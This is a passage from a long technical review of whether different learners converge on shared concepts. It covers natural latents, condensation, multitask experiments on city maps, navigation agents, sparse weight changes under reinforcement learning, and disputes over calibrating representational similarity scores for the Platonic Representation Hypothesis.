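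Some error is unavoidable even for measurements that agree very well. If two quantities follow bell curves and are almost perfectly correlated, any hidden variable must have either a mediation error or a redundancy error of about a fifth of a bit, even by the lenient measure. An error of that size is negligible when the quantities share dozens of bits but serious when they share only one. Wentworth and Lorell expect good natural latents where a system has a clear gap between time scales, so that some features, such as the energy of a gas, almost never change over a given period while everything else is thoroughly scrambled.

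### Agents who almost agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had found a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A million random bits go into a channel and a million come out. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. About 50 bits of evidence, very little for a system of this size, would bring either round to the other's view. But Alice's natural latent contains all million bits, and Bob's is empty. Both latents satisfy mediation and redundancy to within about a billionth of a bit.

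Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how a whole field divides up its subject, and a sensible agent with two rival theories would keep separate concepts for each. Others pointed out that two learners trained on slightly different data probably won't differ in the way Alice and Bob do. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct natural latents that limits how much two agents' versions can differ, but the limit weakens as the number of parts grows.

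This gap matters for comparing people with AI systems. One reader of the 2025 paper hoped to apply the theorem wherever a superintelligent system predicts only slightly better than people do. The system's concepts for that part of the world would then have to contain ours, at least approximately. But this use requires a version of the theorem that tolerates small disagreements in prediction, and the channel example shows that no such version holds for every kind of small disagreement.

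### How far the theorem supports the natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem is relevant to the claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same concepts, but it applies only to agents that already agree in their predictions and have hidden variables that explain how the parts are related. An agent trained on reward alone may never learn to predict much of what it sees.

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only a weak form of sharing. Alice's concept can be computed from Bob's variable, but Bob may not have a separate variable for it or act on it. For example, Bob could use the full record of Carol's first 1,000 flips as his hidden variable. The share of heads is a function of that record, but Bob may never have counted the heads.

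Wentworth and Lorell do offer two intuitions for expecting more. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system that has to predict one part from the other through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that has to cope with losing some of its inputs should tend to track it. The first intuition depends on the system having to predict everything it can. If Carol is paid only for guessing which side will win in the second run, she needs to remember only which side won in the first. A narrow channel then pushes her towards the first row of the table rather than the variables that explain more.

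The theorem does not cover Harwood's pixel board. If every pixel starts out black or white at random, the pixels are independent and there is no correlation for a latent to explain, so their only natural latent is one that never changes. Neither "top half" nor "outer rim" is a natural latent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect agents A and B to share either.

In 2023, three researchers published a long review of Wentworth's programme. They accepted that the hypothesis was plausible but argued that the theorems were not strong evidence for it. One of several deeper problems they raised was that information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If Alice's variable is a number and Bob's is the same number scrambled by such a function, each determines the other, but nobody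 could translate his into hers. Wentworth agreed and said that how agents encode their concepts had become his main topic. The 2025 theorem doesn't address this problem.

The reviewers also objected that the results depend on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room. If the parts are the two positions, each reveals the side. A physicist could instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the displacement from one to the other. The midpoint still reveals the side, but the displacement doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because influences travel between neighbouring places and agents' senses don't mix up distant patches of space. One reviewer was not convinced, since physicists use midpoints all the time. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because it assumes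 that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the parts.

Another criticism was that earlier theorems described what happens at infinite distance, where even the speed of a gear would be lost in noise. The 2025 version does apply to finite systems. The reviewers also complained that there had been no major experiments after two years, although testing was the original aim. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on small image-recognition networks, and that he ran experiments to find the right definitions rather than to persuade others. A reader raised a further problem. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, nothing about any one of them reveals that there are three objects, so "three" is not redundant across them, even though it seems as natural as any concept could be.

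A related field studies when data determine a model's hidden variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how changes in the data across conditions reveal the hidden structure to learners that observe them. Alice and Bob observe no such changes, because the theorem gives them a single fixed set of probabilities.

### Concepts as answers to questions

A natural latent has to show up in every part of a system, but most concepts apply to only some parts. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published a theory called *condensation* that allows a separate hidden variable for each group of parts. Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors may ask any of the questions on a fixed list, including several at once. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with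 any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

Suppose there are two questions, one about each of the dealer's cards. The colour of the backs takes 1 bit to record and each face takes 5.7. If one notebook holds everything, the clerk fetches 12.4 bits for any question. If each card has its own notebook, the clerk fetches 6.7 bits for a question about one card, but 13.4 for a visitor who asks about both, because the colour is recorded in both notebooks. The best arrangement has one notebook for the colour, tagged with both questions, and one for each card's face. The clerk then fetches 6.7 bits for one card and 12.4 for both.

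In the mathematical version, the questions are variables and the notebooks are hidden variables Y_A, where A is the set of tags. The cost of a set of questions B is

cost(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_C with more tags than A, including all of A's)

where the sum runs over every A that has a question in common with B, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The condition reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook also has the more general ones to hand. The cost can never be lower than the uncertainty about the answers themselves. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions, as the three notebooks do.

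Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions match. The contents of a notebook and all the more general ones above it, taken together, determine the contents of the corresponding notebooks in the other condensation, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, showed that Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case, in which one general notebook holds everything that the parts share. They also gave an example that needs more than one general notebook, with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a notebook for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group. A point in one cluster gives little information about the exact centre of another, so no single natural latent over all the points could include every centre.

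Perfect condensations are as rare as exact natural latents, and imperfect ones agree less closely. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes conditions under which two nearly perfect condensations still match one to one. The groups of observations that different variables influence must be clearly distinct. In a picture of a tree, for example, the whole tree must be much larger than a branch, so that we can work out its overall shape without looking at any particular branch.

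A random walk, a long series of steps each taken forward or back at random, has no such gap. One agent could organise the walk by recording the position at the halfway point, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another could start with the position a third of the way along. Both schemes satisfy their own version of mediation exactly, but their variables don't correspond one to one, because it takes a few variables in one scheme to nearly determine each variable in the other. This resembles the gas that has not yet settled, where many summaries are equally correct and differ only gradually. Translation is still possible, but the concepts don't form the discrete set that Wentworth expects.

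Purposes can also affect a condensation through the choice of given variables, which Demski suggests reading as questions that interest us and not simply as observations. A perfect condensation depends on which questions are on the list, not on how often visitors ask each one. If visitors ask only about the faces of the cards, not the backs, the two answers have nothing in common, so there is no longer a notebook for the colour, although the dealer deals exactly as before. Agents with different rewards may need answers to different questions, and Eisenstat's theorem compares only condensations that start from the same list.

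## Experiments that change the task or reward and keep the world fixed

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained different networks to answer different questions about the same map. The map contains 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Every city has a random number for a name, and the networks never receive its coordinates. They train only on lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities, and learn to predict each character from the ones before it.

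Park wrote seven kinds of questions. No single kind fully determines the map, because some changes to the whole map would leave all the answers to that kind of question the same.

| Task | What the network has to work out | Changes to the map that alter no answer | Activity after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Moving, turning, mirroring | Threads |
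| Perimeter | The perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners | Moving, turning, mirroring | A sheet |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | Moving, turning, mirroring, resizing | A sheet |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Moving, and any stretching or skewing that preserves areas | Arcs |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Moving, resizing | Separate clusters |
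| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | Moving, turning, mirroring, stretching, skewing | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others | Moving, turning, mirroring, stretching, skewing | (not learned) |

Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from random weights. Trained on one task each, the networks learned every task except crossing. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from all six successful kinds of network with an R² close to 1, so in that sense they all held the concept of position. But they arranged the cities very differently, as the last column shows. CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance networks resembled the others least. Unfinished training does not explain these differences, because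 each arrangement formed in roughly the first 15% of training and barely changed afterwards, while the answers kept improving.

Chance explains some of them. Two networks with the same task but different random starting weights could also differ considerably.

Park then trained each network on two or three tasks and compared only networks with no tasks in common, which allows 105 comparisons between pairs of tasks and 70 between sets of three. Average CKA in the last three of the six layers rose to about 0.85 with two tasks and stayed there with three. In the layer before those, it was still rising at three tasks. Networks with the same tasks but different starting weights also became more alike. No network had learned Crossing alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the cities along the strongest directions of activity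 gave a recognisable world map without any probe.

### Why more tasks could leave fewer solutions

Park's experiment tests the *multitask scaling hypothesis*, one proposed reason why large networks might converge on a shared picture of reality. According to the hypothesis, the more tasks a network can do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so more capable networks have fewer ways to differ.

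The table shows how this could work. A network that answers only "inside" questions could use a map stretched to three times its proper height, because stretching never moves a city across an outline. If the network also has to report distances, the stretched map gives wrong answers. Since a usable map has to suit every task, adding a task can only shrink the set of usable maps, just as adding value functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models.

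The argument needs two further assumptions. The first is that the network's later layers have limited power. Otherwise the network could store the stretched map and correct for the stretching whenever it computed a distance, and the set wouldn't have to shrink. The second is that the sets for different tasks shrink around a shared solution, since networks whose sets shrink around different solutions need not become more alike. The second assumption probably holds for Park's networks, because all seven tasks are about the same two numbers for each city.

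*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also supports this explanation. It trained recurrent networks on tasks that involved a few hidden variables and together depended on all of them. The more tasks a network trained on, the more accurately a decoder could read the variables from its activity. The decoder was almost as accurate in a part of the variables' range left out of its training (median r² of 0.96) as when it had trained on the whole range (0.97).

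*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves a related result for hidden variables that each have a few possible values. Its networks contain a layer whose units compete in groups, with one winner per group. Under certain conditions, training on enough independent tasks forces this layer to recover the hidden variables, up to a renaming of their values. The theory requires at least as many tasks as the total number of values across all the variables (twelve for three variables with four values each), although simulations succeeded with fewer. The training tasks correspond to the sufficiently rich set of games in Wentworth's theorem, and both results assume that all the tasks concern one system.

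### What Park's networks can decide

The rise in CKA matches the natural abstraction hypothesis's prediction that learners with broader tasks will become more alike even if they share no task. But the result does not clearly count against the goal-relative view. Every task requires the cities' positions, so that view also predicts that all the networks will encode position, and the single-task networks already did. The second task changed how prominently and how regularly they encoded it, and CKA is sensitive to such differences. If the cities were spread equally in both directions, a map and a copy stretched to three times its height would have a CKA of only 0.78, although a linear probe would read both perfectly.

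The design also changes the evidence when it changes the task. Park's networks get no information about the world except the answers to their own questions, whereas Harwood's agents A and B both see the whole board. A network that never gets a question about altitude has no data on altitude, so we couldn't attribute its failure to learn altitude to its goals. A closer test would give every network the same full description of each city, including some facts that only certain tasks use, and vary only the questions.

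The number of distinct examples could also have caused the convergence. Every network was trained on 42 million lines in total, but Park generated only a million distinct lines per task, so a network with two tasks was trained on twice as much distinct text as a network with one. Park attributes the convergence to the diversity of the tasks, and the single-task networks did answer accurately. However, training a single-task network on two million distinct lines would separate the two explanations.

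A shared design can also raise CKA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights, and 0.612 between trained ones. All of Park's networks have the same design, so their similarity could come from the design rather than from what they learned. The failed crossing networks provide a rough check. They had the same design and as much training as the others, but their CKA with the others was close to zero, so the design alone does not produce 0.85.

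### Adding a hundred invented cities

Park next tested whether a network with a shared map will use it for new facts. The seven-task network learned about 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Its new training data contained 100,000 lines about Atlantis, all from a single task, and some of the old lines to keep it from forgetting the other cities. If the network keeps one map for all its tasks, it should be able to learn where a city is from questions about angles and then answer questions about its distance from Paris.

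After training on angles, the network could use the new cities to a significant extent in every task, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances.

Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance consistently did worse than this, so adding correct information about distances made the network worse at using the new cities in other tasks. This happened because the network had stored the new cities outside its map of the ordinary ones. A probe trained on ordinary cities made nearly ten times larger errors in locating Atlantis when the new training had included distances. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so its position in the ocean was not the cause. Doubling the network's width did not fix the problem with distances.

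The networks trained on distance alone also had the most unusual internal geometry. More generally, the CKA between two single-task networks partly predicted how well knowledge of Atlantis carried over from one task to the other in the seven-task network. Park describes this as a correlation, and because only one task clearly diverged, we can't tell what about distance causes the failure.

This is relevant to the fourth premise of the shared-subgoal argument, that an agent can learn a missing concept when it needs to. Park's network already had the right concept and only had to apply it to new cases, but whether it did depended on the task used to train it on those cases. Two learners could therefore start with matching maps and end up with different ones as they learn new things for different purposes.

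### Agents that look for different objects

Park's networks predict text and take no actions. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues came closer to Harwood's setup in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) by training simulated robots in detailed scans of real rooms. At each step, a robot receives a camera image and the name of a target, such as a fridge. It can then move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. It earns reward for getting closer to the target and for stopping with a good view of it.

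The researchers randomly split the objects in a room into two sets, A and B. They rewarded some robots for finding objects in set A and the rest for finding objects in set B. The rooms, actions and network design were the same for both groups. After about 61 million steps, the researchers compared the networks' image-processing layers. They measured how closely the activity of combinations of units in one network rose and fell with that of combinations in another, giving more weight to combinations that accounted for more of the activity.

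The researchers compared each A robot with each B robot. As a baseline, they also compared robots that had the same targets but different random starting weights. The distances were about the same in both comparisons. This result held for three different splits of the objects, in four other environments, and with a second network design. When they froze the image layers of an A robot and trained only the rest of the network on set B, the robot learned faster than one trained from scratch.

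This is evidence against a strong goal-relative view, on which any change in reward should change the learner's concepts. The evidence is more convincing because the robots could choose where to go. Robots with different targets can spend their time in different places, which should have made their networks less alike.

But the two rewards are very similar. A robot looking for a fridge and a robot looking for a sofa both have to recognise walls, doorways and furniture, and each set contained several objects. The image layers never receive the name of the target, so any concept specific to the goal could form in the later layers, which the researchers did not compare. On Harwood's board, this would be like comparing only the layers that locate the cursor.

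The study also needed to compare two tasks that should produce different image layers, to show that its measure can detect such a difference. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the reward had an effect smaller than the variation between random starts.

### The learning method as a rival cause

The maze study by Halvagal and colleagues suggests how large the other influences can be. With the same maze and reward, DQN grouped positions by role and PPO by best action. Each pattern appeared before the network's performance peaked, so it formed while the network was still learning the task.

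The researchers used mirror images to look for the same difference in two games where they could not work out every equivalent situation. In pole-balancing, both methods produced similar activity for situations that called for the same action, but only DQN also did so for mirrored situations. In the Atari game Pong, DQN's activity was slightly more similar for mirrored screens than for random ones, while PPO grouped screens by action, mostly in its last layers.

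These differences may affect what a network can learn next. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. Space Invaders and Breakout are both symmetrical from left to right, and DQN's average score in Breakout was 5.45 after training on Space Invaders, compared with 4.15 without it. PPO's score was about 5.1 either way. Pong is symmetrical from top to bottom, and DQN's score there was 5.9 after training on Space Invaders, compared with 11.8 without it. These results are only suggestive because each condition had three runs, and the researchers call for a test that adds DQN's grouping to PPO directly.

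They also gave the maze to a large language model as text, in several formats. In every format, positions with the same best action produced similar activity. Positions that play the same role produced clearly similar activity only when the text drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the same connections in random order. The model's weights were the same throughout, so what researchers find inside a network can depend on how they describe the world to it, as well as on what it has learned.

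None of these comparisons varied the reward, so they don't test the goal-relative view directly. But they show that a study of reward has to keep the learning method and the form of the input fixed. Training both DQN and PPO on each of two rewards in the same maze would show whether the learning method or the reward matters more.

### One network that learns its reward late

The player in Wentworth's example doesn't learn the win condition until late in the game. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) put a transformer in roughly the same position. They trained it on five-by-five grids. Movement worked the same way in every grid, but the location of the reward and the signals that identified each square changed. The network received a record of another agent wandering through the grid, then a starting square, and had to choose the best action.

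The network performed almost optimally in new grids once the record included a single visit to the reward. It took a shortcut absent from the record in over 60% of simulations, compared with 2% for an agent that moved at random. Its internal activity came to reflect the layout of the grid, and these internal layouts lined up across grids whose signals had nothing in common.

This is what Wentworth's example would lead us to expect. However, Fang and Rajan trained the network to copy correct actions, not with reward, and they did not set out to compare separate agents. Training a second network with the reward always in the same square would show whether uncertainty about the reward, and not just the variety of signals, makes the network learn the layout. Fang and Rajan also found that the network stored partial results in memory and looked them up when it had to act, rather than planning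 by a standard method such as simulating moves on an internal map. An agent can apparently have a map-like concept without using it to simulate moves.

### Language models with a shared past

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict an enormous amount of text. They then often improve it with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Copies of one pretrained model can receive different rewards, so they look like an ideal large-scale version of agents A and B.

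*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights appeared unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, only 6–15% stayed the same.

Different training runs also tended to change the same weights. One comparison used two copies of a model trained with different data, algorithms and random seeds. The first copy learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the second from rewards for its reasoning. Of the weights that changed in the first copy, 59% also changed in the second, compared with 23% expected by chance.

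The claim that most weights stay the same needs correcting, because the format they are stored in hides small changes. These models use a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 1 looks the same until it has moved by about 0.004. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the apparently unchanged weights did change when they made each training step larger. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. Reinforcement learning therefore changes much of the network, but many of the changes are too small for the format to record.

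Zhu and colleagues used a stricter test for unchanged weights and still found that reinforcement learning left far more of the stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did (36–92% compared with 0.6–19%). Reinforcement learning also barely moved the strongest directions in each layer's weights, including in models rewarded for using tools, searching the web or following instructions.

Zhu and colleagues then compared five models that had started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model and trained on mathematics, computer code or a mixture. In one middle layer, of the weights that had changed in at least one of two models, 55–60% had changed in both, depending on the part of the layer, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. This measure records only whether a weight changed, so it would include a weight that two rewards had pushed in opposite directions.

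### Which features reinforcement learning changes

Weights are a poor guide to concepts, so Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared internal features directly. They trained two copies each of a 4-billion-weight and a 7-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. They then used a *crosscoder*, a separate network that learns a single list of features with which to describe the activity of several models at once. For each feature, they calculated

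share = ‖w_tuned‖ / (‖w_original‖ + ‖w_tuned‖)

where each w gives the feature's contribution to one model's activity and ‖ ‖ is its total size. A feature found only in the original model scores 0, a feature found only in the retrained model scores 1, and a feature that matters equally in both scores 0.5.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features that scored above 0.8 and dropped some of the original ones. Reinforcement learning produced very few features at either extreme, although it raised the smaller model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 26% to 77%.

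The small changes affected performance outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the smaller model's score on a common-sense test from 20% to 50%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 20%. In the larger model, reinforcement learning barely changed the score, but supervised fine-tuning cut it from 78% to 30%.

Shi and colleagues looked for the features responsible by selecting questions that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. In all five non-mathematical tests, 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one were consistently more active on these questions. Switching off the 50 features made the smaller model fail on 14–46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. Boosting them in the original model, which had failed all these questions, made it answer 21–38% correctly. They conclude that the original model already had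 the knowledge and needed only a signal to use it.

The selection of questions probably exaggerates this effect. The retrained model had answered every selected question correctly and the original model had answered them all incorrectly, so any disturbance could only lower the retrained model's score and raise the original's. Switching off and boosting 50 random features would show how much of the effect depends on the particular features used here. Still, we would expect this pattern if reward mainly changes which existing concepts a model uses and how strongly it uses them.

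### What the shared start supplies

Copies of one pretrained model start with the same concepts, whatever the reason those concepts formed, so finding shared concepts after training the copies on different rewards does not show that the world favours those concepts. If agents A and B on the pixel board were copies of a network that already knew about halves and rims, finding both concepts in both agents would not show what either reward produces. Some shared features may be leftovers, like the "top half" unit that B might keep from earlier training on A's reward. Shi and colleagues tested whether a few dozen features affect behaviour, but did not test the much larger number that both models inherited.

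Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the starting point matters. They rearranged the weights in two layers of a pretrained model without changing its outputs, then trained it by reinforcement learning as before. In the rearranged layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. The overlap stayed high in all the other layers. Some drop is unavoidable because the same computation now uses weights in different places, and the test uses this fact to show that training follows the structure left by pretraining.

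Reinforcement learning may also stay close to that structure because the model learns from answers it produced itself, so each step favours some of the things it already does over others. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this mattered more than the penalty many developers add to keep a model close to its starting point. About 69.8% of the weights appeared unchanged with the penalty, and 68.8% without it.

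Both main views can therefore explain these results. A defender of the goal-relative view can say that a model's concepts come from its first and by far its longest training, in predicting text, and that a brief second goal is unlikely to replace them. A defender of natural abstraction can say that predicting so much text gave the model the natural concepts, and that later rewards only affect which of them it uses. Neither study makes the comparison we need, which is between the features of models trained on different rewards. Zhu and colleagues varied the reward but looked at weights, while Shi and colleagues looked at features but varied the training method.

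Inheritance may be good enough for inspecting a model. A researcher who has identified features in a pretrained model can expect to find most of them after this kind of reinforcement learning, whatever the reward. This is less likely after much longer training, because the changes accumulate.

To test whether a shared goal can create shared concepts, researchers have to start with networks that differ. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) gave several networks the outputs of different pretrained vision systems and trained them all to predict how a scene would change. Networks with transformer-based vision systems became more similar in which situations they represented as close together, and parts of well-trained networks could be exchanged. A network with an older, convolutional vision system remained different from the rest. Even with the same world and objective,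 the networks converged only partly, and the extent depended on the design of the vision system each had started from.

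## Similarity among large trained models

Researchers can also compare large networks that various laboratories have already trained for their own purposes. The current debate about these comparisons began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks with different data, different objectives and even different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either should come to represent the reality behind both.

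Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks by nearest-neighbour overlap. Networks that could do many visual tasks arranged photographs in similar ways, while weak networks differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

They then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they compared the ten nearest pictures in the vision network with the ten nearest captions in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision networks. But the overlap reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

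### Why large networks might agree

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes. The first is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which Park's map experiment tested. The second is capacity. If an objective has a best possible representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, so large networks of different designs should end up with similar representations. The third is a bias towards simplicity. Many networks can fit the same data, but training tends to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

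Capacity and simplicity can make two networks more alike only if their objectives have similar best solutions. They would not make agents A and B on the pixel board more alike, because the agents' simplest programs use different groupings. Huh and colleagues accept a similar limit. They apply their argument only to systems that must do well at many tasks, and say that a network for predicting protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

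They also worked out an idealised case in which networks with different inputs match exactly. A *contrastive learner* receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. It gives each observation a list of numbers, f. Under certain conditions, the best lists satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and the left side multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If snow and sledges occur together five times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 1.6. A learner that sees only photographs and one that reads only words will both arrive at 1.6, provided that every event in the world has exactly one photograph and one word.

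Real data do not meet this condition, because many captions fit the same picture and no picture conveys a belief in free speech. The result still seems to hold roughly in some cases. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs and by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements resembled human judgements of colour similarity. However, the derivation gives both learners the same objective, so although it explains why having different senses might not matter, it does not show what effect different goals would have.

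### Correcting similarity scores for chance

Two networks can have a high CKA even if they have nothing in common. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle* (a different group from the one that studied reinforcement learning on mathematics), give the average score after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

average chance CKA = √(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two networks' activity varies. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with 100 such directions each would score 0.10 by chance, and two with 300 each would score 0.29. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for ten neighbours, regardless of the networks' width.

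*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) pointed out that larger networks tend to be wider, and that greater width alone can raise their CKA. Depth causes a similar problem because researchers usually don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers allow 288 comparisons, and two with 32 and 40 layers allow 1,280. The highest of 1,280 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 288.

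Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by *calibration*, which works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions at random so that they no longer belong to their pictures. Use the same shuffle for all layers, compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say 200 times, and put the 200 results in order together with the real one. The threshold is the value that only ten of the 201 scores exceed, barring ties.
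4. If the real score is no higher than the threshold, set the calibrated score to 0. Otherwise, set it to (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

A real score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. A perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one network's arrangement can be rotated onto another's, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on the arrangement as a whole.

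Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold for the highest score depends mainly on the layers with the largest number of effective directions, so one such layer can raise the threshold for a whole network even if it isn't the layer that matches best. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.22. Calibration changes their scores to 0.22 and 0.18, which puts the larger model below the smaller one.

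The test covered four families of language models. The table shows how consistently CKA with vision networks rose with model size, where 1 means it always rose and −1 means it always fell.

| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. A version of CKA whose chance score averages zero at every layer also kept its trend.

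This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three random numbers fall in rising order one time in six. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data, and a routine choice can reverse even the result that survived calibration. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activity values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers, the BLOOMZ trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

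### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. For 1,024 inputs, each network's tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

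After calibration, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures ranked the 204 pairs of networks almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that networks converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales.

They then required the distances to match as well. A shared neighbour whose distance differed by 10% between the networks counted as 0.91 of a match at the loosest setting, 0.39 at the second and almost nothing at the third. Across these settings, the average neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and tree overlap to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. The requirement can only lower the scores, and these figures would fit distances that differ by about 17% on average. More importantly, the rise with model size also became weaker as the requirement became stricter.

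Overlap between minimum spanning trees is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1, which makes it mostly a local measure. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by a vision network and a language model. In nearly all pairs, the networks also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with size.

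Their theory describes one way an objective could change distances but leave relations alone. If two contrastive learners in a small artificial world have different training objectives, then with enough data each learner's distances become an increasing function of the other's. Which of any two pairs of inputs is closer is then the same for both learners, and so is every neighbour, but their CKA stays below 1. In simulations of 96 pairs of learners, no pair shared the full order of distances among eight inputs after about 270 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. Real vision and language networks do not seem to differ in this way. Allowing for any increasing function, instead of a straight line, explained only about a tenth of a percent more of the mismatch between the distances in a typical pair of networks.

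Another of their experiments shows that distances can differ for reasons unrelated to the goal or the world. They trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data, giving both networks in a pair the same objective and data source. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs matched closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they had. With weight decay, a mild pressure to keep the weights small, pairs matched reliably with about 4,000 or more examples. A low similarity score between agents with different rewards could also be caused by a training detail like this.

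### Broad categories and fine detail

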